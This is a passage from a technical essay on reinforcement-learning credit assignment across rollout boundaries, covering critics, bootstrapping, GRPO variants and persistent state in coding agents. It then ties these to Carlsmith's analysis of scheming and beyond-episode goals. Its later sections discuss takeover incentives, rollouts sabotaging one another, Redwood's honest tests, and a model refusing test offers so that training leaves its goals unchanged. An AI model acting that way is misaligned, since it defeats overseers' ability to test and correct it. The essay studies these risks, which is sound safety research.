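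This error cancels over many rollouts if the current policy generated the data, because it applies equally to every action the agent might take. It still adds noise to each update. If scores from the same repository vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between repositories accounts for 86% of the variance in the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then shrinks the useful differences to about 37% of their size in a group where every rollout starts from the same repository. A PPO critic that takes the repository as input avoids this by subtracting 0.8 from one score and 0.3 from the other.

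Developers could compare each rollout only with others that had the same start. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) similarly groups rollouts by structure, such as the number of searches, for agents that answer questions with a search engine. It reports gains of up to 11.3 points over ordinary GRPO, averaged over seven benchmarks. The paper also suggests that PPO may have a related difficulty, because an accurate critic is hard to train on such varied rollouts.

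A search agent chooses how often to search, so comparing rollouts only within each stratum couldn't teach it which number of searches is best. This problem doesn't arise in a second rollout that inherits a repository, because the agent can't change the state it started from. But once the comparison removes the effect of the starting state, the benefit of tidying the repository in the first rollout no longer affects any update, unless a separate rule credits it to that rollout.

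### Testing agents that should ignore the future

An agent can also learn to invest in later rewards even when its own update never includes them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, as the coding agent does when it changes the repository it will later work in. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

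In their reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it has the same structure as tidying. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the test is for agents that should care only about the present reward, so an agent passes if it defects. The agent can't see its previous action, and in the policy-gradient experiments its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

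The basic learner uses REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with $\gamma = 0$. Krueger and colleagues compared it with three other training methods:

| Training method | Did agents learn to cooperate? | How the later reward had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, $\gamma = 0$ | Almost never | It had none |
| The same, plus population-based training | Often, with large populations and short intervals | Selection of agents whose earlier actions had helped them |
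| The same, plus a second layer of REINFORCE | Only with intervals longer than one step | A sum of observed rewards |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0$ | In 10 of 30 runs, from a special starting point | A correlation between present and previous actions |

Bootstrapping explains none of these results, because with $\gamma = 0$ no prediction of later reward enters the update.

One-step bootstrapping would have missed the benefit of cooperating even with a higher discount factor, because the agent's input is always empty and a critic with the same input gives the same value after either action. If the critic could see the last action, the two values would differ by exactly 1, and cooperating would have the higher estimated return whenever $\gamma$ exceeded 1/2.

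Population-based training runs many agents in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked the agents by their reward on the last of those $T$ steps, which depends partly on what each agent did one step earlier.

The paper illustrates this with five agents that learn only through selection after every step. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting and earns 0.5. Selection then replaces one of the others with a copy of this agent. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, because the last action in its environment was cooperation, while the original defector earns −0.5. If we follow the reward table further, both defectors then earn −0.5 per step and the cooperators still earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors one after the other.

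Cooperation became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. It appeared even when $T = 1$, where selection depends on at most one reward at a time, so a longer time span can't be the only cause.

To test the effect of a longer span separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with a second layer of REINFORCE, which maximized the sum of rewards over the interval. This method credited the earlier action with the observed later reward, as GRPO does when a rollout's score includes the next rollout's reward.

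Q-learning failed the test for a different reason. It estimates each action's value from the average reward that followed that action. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so most defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0.

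During a long stretch of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. It gains 0.5 once, then loses 0.5 on each further defection until the estimate for cooperating is higher again. In the failed runs the paper shows, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. This continued in runs of 50,000 steps.

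To produce these failures, Krueger and colleagues started each agent after a cooperative action and gave it one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise by itself.

REINFORCE avoids Q-learning's mistake because it learns from the current policy's latest random choice, which doesn't depend on the agent's previous action. The benefit of having cooperated earlier therefore raises the reward for both options equally. For the same reason, GRPO's mixed starting points mostly add noise.

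Krueger and colleagues also built a test with no reward. A model predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, and a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict on the next step. Models given ordinary supervised training almost never learned to exploit this, but models trained with large populations often did.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes a sacrifice moves on before the benefit arrives and another learner collects it. In population-based training, the sacrifice then raises a competitor's score, which puts the learner that made it at a disadvantage. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and one-step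 intervals. Q-learning no longer produced any agent that mostly cooperated.

Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news site, where a model learned to predict which articles users would click. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the model became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. This additional change appeared only in models with more than 60% accuracy, and context swapping had little effect on it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the environment become different from one another and each may need different behaviour.

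Context swapping would not stop a bootstrapping agent from tidying code. Suppose several coding agents exchange repositories after every rollout. Each agent sometimes inherits tidy code from others, so its critic still learns that rollouts starting from tidy code earn 0.8. At the cutoff, that critic gives a tidy repository 0.8 regardless of who will work on it next, so tidying keeps its advantage of +0.20 even though the agent itself no longer benefits. Krueger and colleagues' agents had $\gamma = 0$, so this problem couldn't arise.

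### One long task split into segments

Recent language-model training often carries information from one context window to the next because a task is too long to fit in one. In a coding task, for example, the repository stays as it was, and the model continues with a summary of the earlier text. If the system updates the model only after the task ends, it can use the actual result and doesn't need to predict it at each boundary between windows.

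In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents this way, with context windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from that summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times per task. A single final reward for completing the task correctly applies to every segment, including the summaries.

The method uses PPO with a critic and calculates GAE for each segment separately. Placing the final reward at the end of every segment would make it look closer to the early actions than it was. The method therefore multiplies each segment's advantages by

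$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. Li, Hou and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ and the length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 1.5$. If this length is 100,000 tokens for the whole task, a segment followed by 50,000 further tokens gets a factor of about 0.72.

This is an approximation, as they acknowledge. Full GAE would reduce only the weight of later one-step errors, whereas the factor shrinks the whole advantage. An early action that immediately raises the critic's prediction therefore gets less credit than an action in the last segment that raises it by the same amount. The correction still improved results. The table gives scores for a 106-billion-parameter model on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks).

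| Version, all using summaries | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| GRPO-based method | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| Without the correction for distance | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| Without training on the summaries' own tokens | 64.5 | 21.7 |

The last row is the most direct evidence that later rewards shape what the model passes on. In that version, the model still trained on its work after each summary, but the summary got no credit for the result. Its summaries became shorter during training, while the full method's became longer and more detailed. The scores vary by a few points between repeated tests, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

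Li, Hou and colleagues argue that a group average ignores the different histories from which the segments continue. In the GRPO-based method, the group average still compares complete attempts fairly, since they all start from the same task. Their histories differ later because of the model's own summaries, and the final score reflects the quality of those summaries. But the method gives every segment of a rollout the same advantage, so it cannot identify which segment helped.

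*ReSum* (2025) uses this kind of credit for agents that search the web. It normalizes the final reward within a group and copies the resulting advantage to every segment between summaries. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes a similar method for a coding model, in which the final reward applies to all tokens in a chain of summaries. Training makes summaries that lose important information less likely, because the task tends to fail after them. In one test, the model worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000.

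Files can serve the same purpose as summaries. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave agents a workspace that persists for a whole episode, even when text is removed from the context window. In their shopping task, an agent makes six purchases that depend on one another, and the environment clears the transcript after each. PPO with GAE carries later rewards back to the responses in which the agent wrote the files, so a note about the customer's requirements can get credit for a purchase several sessions later.

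The share of episodes in which an agent voluntarily stored information, retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. Across four kinds of task, the trained agent succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 48.0% for one trained with CompactionRL. On shopping tasks the two were almost equal, at 97.1% and 97.5%, so learned summaries can also carry the information those tasks require.

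Luo and colleagues make the six purchases one long task by defining a single return over all of them, though they could have been six separate tasks with separate rewards. *WEAVE* (2026) makes the same choice for software. It joins related changes from a project's history into a single task and measures partial progress in a way that accounts for the dependencies between them. Code that an agent writes for an early change can then help with a later one in the same rollout, and ordinary credit assignment within the rollout covers both changes.

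### Separate tasks that share a state

When each task has its own result, the developers have to decide explicitly whether a later result should affect an earlier task's update. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, do this with pairs of similar tasks. While solving the first task, the agent can write a reusable function, or skill, and save it for the second. The rewards for the two tasks are

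$$R^1 = r^1 + b\,\mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + b,$$

where $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the ordinary rewards between 0 and 1. The bonus $b$ is 1 if the agent solves the second task with a skill from the first, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four agents solve both tasks, but only two reuse a skill. With ordinary GRPO, all four would tie on the first task and learn nothing from it. With the bonus, the two that wrote a useful skill score 2 and the others score 1. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, because the method subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The bonus rewards the earlier task for an observed later success, without using a critic.

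The agent earns the bonus for the first task only if it also succeeds at that task, so it can't get it by giving up success now for a better skill later. In the tidy-code example, if tidying lowered the first reward from 1 to 0.9, the agent would lose the bonus as well.

Wang and colleagues note that the agents in a group start the second task with different skill libraries. In the example, the two agents that didn't reuse a skill get an advantage of −0.5 on this task too, although they solved it. If they had no suitable skill to reuse, the update discourages successful work because they didn't save one in their earlier rollout.

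On a test with simulated apps, the method solved all three tasks in a scenario 60.7% of the time, compared with 51.8% for GRPO. It also took fewer steps, averaging 12.1 instead of 16.4. The GRPO version had neither the skill library nor the bonus, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing reward back.

In other systems, the agent makes several attempts at the same task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, reset the environment after each failed attempt but let the agent keep its history and a written reflection on what went wrong. What persists is therefore the agent's context, and the return for an early action includes the rewards of later attempts:

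$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0.$$

Here $g^{(n)}_t$ is the usual return within attempt $n$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a separate discount between attempts, 0.6 by default. With that default, an action that lowers reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.5 in the next attempt has a net value of −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.2. Its net value is positive only if $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above 0.2, whatever the discount within an attempt.

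Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with up to three attempts per task. They report that their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update. The return formula works with PPO or GRPO because the returns that the algorithm receives already include the later rewards.

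*MAGE* (2026) changes the reward to the improvement over the previous attempt. With two attempts that earn $R_1$ and $R_2$, and ignoring the discount within each attempt, the return for an early action is

$$R_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}(R_2 - R_1) = (1-\gamma_{\text{traj}})R_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}R_2.$$

A good first attempt now makes improvement harder, so the first reward counts for less. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the same early action is worth −0.04 + 0.30 = +0.26. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 1$, only the second attempt counts, and training would give the agent no reason to do well on the first except to prepare for the second.

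Real codebases persist between requests without special setup. Cursor, which develops the Composer coding model, also trains it on interactions with users and can release an improved version about every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the new one increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. Whether an edit survives depends on what happens after the agent makes it, so a reward based on survival would train the agent for later consequences even without a critic. If training scored each request only by its immediate result, the benefit of tidy code would count toward whichever later request needed it.

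## What counts as the episode when the critic looks past the cutoff

When an algorithm bootstraps at a cutoff, or an environment carries over to the next rollout, it is not obvious where an episode ends. This matters for an argument about scheming in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, as he defines it, does well in training in order to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. It needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, because a model that only wants reward on the current episode gains nothing by waiting.

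### The intuitive and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers find natural to call an episode and to reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action that training "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". By definition, training doesn't directly pressure the model to care what happens after that stretch ends.

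Even in ordinary language-model training, what someone calls an episode can differ from how far ahead training pressures the model to think. The computation a transformer does at one token also feeds into its predictions of later tokens, so training shapes that computation to help with those too. Someone who called the prediction of a single token an episode might miss this and conclude that training never pressures the model to think further ahead.

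Selection outside the main algorithm can also lengthen the incentivized episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. He expects this kind of pressure to be much weaker than that from gradient updates, depending on the details.

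### Why later outcomes put no direct pressure on the model

Carlsmith's basic argument is that an update can't depend on events that haven't happened yet. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on an action's effects more than six months later. The incentivized episode is therefore at most six months long and may be much shorter.

In a later part of the report, Carlsmith draws two conclusions about goals that reach further than the episode:

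- Training doesn't directly pressure the model to have them.
- Training discourages them whenever they lead the model to give up reward within the episode.

For example, a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might decide that writing a letter urging the world to work on the problem would make an eventual solution more likely. The model would get no reward for the letter, and the update would make such letters less likely.

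A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes at a time could end up with the goal of collecting them over all time, perhaps because that goal is simpler for the network to represent. Carlsmith doesn't count this as direct pressure toward the longer-term goal, because a model whose goal covered only the ten minutes could have earned the same reward.

In a note, Carlsmith considers a human overseer who can foresee how many coins an action will bring in and applies the update before the coins arrive. If the forecast is perfect, the update is the same as one applied afterwards. Carlsmith still decides not to extend the incentivized episode to cover such cases. He requires the consequences to happen first and then influence the gradients. He adds that prediction is one way short incentivized episodes might produce models that optimize over long horizons.

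His example is a human forecaster, but a critic at a cutoff does the same job.

### A purchase just before the cutoff

Adding a pickaxe to the gold-coin example shows the difficulty. Rollouts last ten minutes, and rewards are not discounted. A few seconds before the cutoff, the model can spend 1 coin on a pickaxe that will bring in 5 coins over the following twenty minutes.

If the algorithm uses zero as the value after the last step, buying the pickaxe is worth −1 and training discourages it. A correct critic estimates that value at 5 coins, so buying is worth −1 + 5 = +4 and training encourages it. Nobody has earned those 5 coins yet when the algorithm makes the update, so they can't have influenced it. The critic learned what pickaxes are worth from pickaxes the model bought in earlier rollouts.

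In Carlsmith's own examples, the outcomes that training punishes the model for ignoring are also the outcomes that cause the gradients. Here they are different. Training punishes the model for ignoring the next twenty minutes, but only the ten minutes before the cutoff, together with the critic's earlier training, affect the update. This leaves two ways to describe the result:

- **The long reading:** The incentivized episode extends past the rollout, as far as the critic's predictions affect the update. A model that wants coins over the next half hour has a goal within the episode.
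- **The short reading:** The rollout is the episode. The same model has a beyond-episode goal, and training gave it that goal.

Carlsmith's note on prediction supports the short reading, but his second conclusion is false under that reading. The update discourages a model from keeping its coin to get as many as possible within the ten minutes, and encourages it to give up a coin for the sake of more after the ten minutes end. Someone who treats the rollout as the episode therefore can't rely on training to discourage the model from sacrificing reward within it. The long reading keeps the second conclusion but drops the rule that consequences have to happen before they count.

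In a comment published with Carlsmith's text, a reader objects that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, and that Carlsmith can't use a definition to rule out pressure towards longer-term goals. The pickaxe is a concrete example. We can use the definition to settle which events caused an update, but we have to look at the algorithm to find out which behaviour the update favours.

### Resets favour the short reading

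If the environment resets at ten minutes, the pickaxe disappears and the 5 coins never arrive. The pickaxe produced nothing, so no training update depends on what it produced. Under Carlsmith's causal definition, the incentivized episode is therefore at most ten minutes long, whereas the long reading would include twenty minutes that never happen.

Strangely, training favours a purchase that never pays off during training, much like the avoided jump in the Last Moment problem. The purchase could first pay off in deployment, if the environment there doesn't reset.

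The critic's predictions can even reach further than the whole of training. Suppose each step in the Last Moment problem takes a day, with $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, and training lasts the 181 days from January to July. State B has a correct value of −100. Penalties at least 181 days away contribute

$$-\frac{0.99^{181}}{1-0.99} \approx -16$$

of that. Since a critic can learn the full −100 from short rollouts, updates would take account of penalties from after the end of training, which no one had observed. Carlsmith's six-month limit holds for observed consequences but not for predicted ones. And the prediction is correct only if B costs as much next year as it did this week.

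### Carried-over state favours the long reading

Now suppose the model keeps the pickaxe and starts the next rollout with it. The 5 coins arrive too late to affect the update for that purchase. But they become training data for the critic, and the critic's new estimate affects the update the next time the model buys a pickaxe. If pickaxes turned out to break immediately, the critic would learn this and later updates would discourage buying them.

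So some gradients depend on what the purchase led to, although the algorithm applies them to other purchases. Carlsmith's definition refers to gradients that are causally sensitive to the consequences of the model's actions, and it doesn't require the update to concern the same action. So his definition arguably supports the long reading here, even without an exception for predictions.

He discusses a similar case, in which an agent can each day take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. He thinks basic policy-gradient methods learn to take the 1, though he calls his understanding hazy. That is right if each day's update includes only that day's reward. If the algorithm uses a correct critic's estimate at the end of the day, and the critic's input shows whether the 10 was passed on, giving is better by $10\gamma - 1$, so training favours giving whenever $\gamma$ is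 above 0.1.

The short reading, which treats each window as an episode, seems even less natural for T-PPO. An answer's own reward enters the policy's updates only in the answer's last window, so on this reading wanting the answer to be correct is a beyond-episode goal until then, and hardly anyone would describe it that way. The critic trains on the results of finished answers, so here too there is a causal path from results to later updates.

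*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, whether or not they belong to the same transcript. This definition leads to the same conclusion about T-PPO. All the tokens of an answer share one reward, so the answer is the episode. With the pickaxe, the first rollout gets credit for coins earned in the second, but not the other way around.

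The essay also observes that with exponential discounting and rewards at several steps, the model at each step has no incentive to constrain what it does at the next. Bootstrapping extends this consistency across the cutoff. If the value after the last step is instead set to zero, the model has an incentive to keep its coin at the end of one rollout, even though it would be better off starting the next with the pickaxe.

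Alex Ray thinks, without much confidence, that episode boundaries are permeable and will probably become obsolete. When state carries over between episodes and the algorithm bootstraps, the boundary already has little effect on which behaviour training reinforces.

### Inferring a time horizon from the length of a rollout

A developer can't show that a model has been trained to care about at most one hour just by pointing out that no rollout lasted longer. The incentive may reach further if the algorithm bootstraps at the cutoff, or if a grader predicts later results. The discount may also make it much shorter than the rollout, as it did for the walking robot in the GAE experiments.

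This kind of inference comes up in discussions of whether an AI might try to take power. Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* drew a reply that sneaky power-seeking should be desirable to a model only if it pays off within some time $T$, and that $T$ is currently small. If $T$ means the length of the rollout, the argument leaves out the critic. That omission matters because the essay is about a future "brain-like" AI, which Byrnes expects to be a variation on reinforcement learning with a critic.

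However, the extensions in the cases so far are modest. Hopper's critic looked about 100 steps ahead, and the critic in T-PPO extended the horizon to three times the length of a window. Extending a horizon from ten minutes to thirty would hardly make a takeover worthwhile. The discount also limits the extension. At 0.99 per day, an outcome ten years away has a weight of about $10^{-16}$. The critic's estimates are also only guesses for kinds of consequence that its data don't cover. The reply's conclusion may well be right for current systems, but the length of the rollouts doesn't establish it.

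Redwood Research argues that the risk from a reward-seeking model depends on how long it thinks its episode is. A model that is rewarded after building a single training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humans before it gets the reward. If it thinks its entire deployment is one episode, a takeover becomes a more plausible way to get reward. The episode length the model assumes could differ from both the rollout length and the critic's horizon.

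The same essay proposes "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated container. A model that wants only current reward should take the offer, even if the developers then won't deploy it. Training with a bootstrapped cutoff might make a model willing to give up some reward now for more in half an hour, but it should still take the offer if the cost comes weeks later. A critic would start to undermine the test only if its predictions covered the consequences of losing deployment.

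A critic might also give rollouts an incentive to harm one another. Redwood Research points out that GRPO would favour a rollout that sabotaged the others in its group, because it scores each rollout relative to the others. It suggests that training with a value network might similarly favour a rollout that harmed others starting from similar inputs, presumably because their low rewards would lower the critic's baseline. This incentive concerns events outside the rollout, but it doesn't depend on a value estimate at the cutoff.

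### An incentive in training and a goal in the model

Both readings concern the incentives created by the training setup, meaning which behaviour the updates make more likely. They don't establish the trained model's goals, which are the outcomes it would change its behaviour to bring about, including in situations it has never encountered.

Suppose that after training with a critic's estimate at the cutoff, the model reliably buys the pickaxe. At least four things could explain this, and they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes:

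| Explanation for the purchases | If the game really ends at ten minutes | If the pickaxe only starts to pay after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of buying pickaxes | Buys | Buys |
| Wants coins over the next half hour | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| Wants coins over all time | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| Wants a high estimate from the critic | Buys if the critic would still rate the pickaxe highly | Buys if the critic would still rate the pickaxe highly |

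Alex Turner, among others, doubts that a trained agent will pursue its training signal. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and isn't a target for the agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what kinds of motive training selects for, uses Turner's example of a circuit that makes a robot grab trash when it sees it. The circuit gains influence because grabbing trash leads to reward, even though the circuit contains no representation of reward.

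The same argument applies to a value estimate at a cutoff. The estimate affects how strongly the update encourages the purchase, but the update may strengthen something in the network as simple as "buy a pickaxe when one is for sale". PPO's critic isn't used after training, so the trained policy doesn't automatically make the same forecast.

*The behavioral selection model* also gives a reason to expect more general motives. When a model has no narrow rule for an unfamiliar environment but knows what would score well, the update strengthens motives that apply everywhere, such as seeking reward. The essay concedes that training may be too uniform for this to happen, in which case a collection of narrow motives could earn nearly the maximum reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to very different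 outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

According to a note in the original essay, standard policy-gradient methods are more complex than its simple model, but the added complexity doesn't change the essay's account. That seems right when the critic is only a baseline. Bootstrapping at the cutoff does change the account, because the rollout's reward no longer fully explains which behaviour training selects. The critic's estimate is a separate cause, and it depends on rewards from other rollouts.

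Redwood Research's "return-on-the-action seeker" helps describe the last row of the table. This model pursues whatever reinforces its current action, which in the simplest methods is the return. When language-model training gives a single reward at the end, the model behaves just like one that pursues reward on the episode. With a bootstrapped cutoff, the estimated return ends in $\gamma^{T-t}V(s_T)$, so the model would also try to reach states where the critic's value estimate is high.

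Wanting later coins and wanting a high estimate lead to different behaviour only where the critic is wrong. If the critic overrated shiny pickaxes, a model that sought high estimates would buy them even after learning that they didn't work. Carlsmith raises a similar concern about human evaluators. A company could reward a model for actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit, and the model could learn to optimize the evaluation instead of the profit. With a critic, carried-over state offers some protection, because the poor results of shiny pickaxes would eventually correct the critic.

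*Human preferences as RL critic values* takes the opposite view to Turner's about where an agent's goals lie. It suggests that a critic system may largely govern human behaviour, and that developers could inspect and edit an AI's values more easily in a critic than in the rest of the network. This view fits agents that consult value estimates when they act, such as the Q-learning agent in the three-step gridworld, but not a language model whose critic isn't used after training.

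### Long-term goals without a critic

A model could also acquire a long-term goal in training without a critic. Carlsmith suggests that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve problems in five-minute episodes may still care whether a problem gets solved after the episode ends. He also notes that models may measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which needn't correspond to hours or days. A goal limited to 100 keystrokes might extend over a month if the user replies slowly.

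Training with GRPO and a score that ignores everything after the limit therefore doesn't rule out beyond-episode goals. Byrnes raises the same concern in the exchange about his essay, warning that a setup that seems bound to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones too. The person who had replied to him agrees that this might happen, but thinks it justifies a much more measured conclusion than his.

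Bootstrapping could still make long-term goals more likely to survive. If the value after the last step is set to zero, a model that wants coins over all time will buy a pickaxe just before the cutoff, and the update will discourage the purchase. The cutoff therefore regularly penalizes long-term goals. If the critic's estimate is used instead, the update encourages the same purchase, and training no longer distinguishes a model that cares about the next half hour from one that cares about all time. To tell them apart, developers would have to offer payoffs beyond what the critic can predict, such as a pickaxe that starts producing coins only after a year.

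Bootstrapping may also help lengthen a goal that starts out short-term. Carlsmith doubts that training could easily turn a short-term goal into one that motivates scheming, because each small change to the network would have to improve the reward. A bootstrapped cutoff can favour each small extension of the model's horizon, up to the limit of how far ahead the critic predicts. Scheming would usually require a longer horizon, one that extends past the end of training. Still, Carlsmith has an intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, although he says it isn't clear how to justify it.

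He is fairly optimistic about removing long-term goals early on, by offering the model chances to give up reward in the episode for more reward later and then updating against that choice. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that already understands this, and whose goal is coins over all time, could turn down the year-long pickaxe so that training doesn't change its goal.
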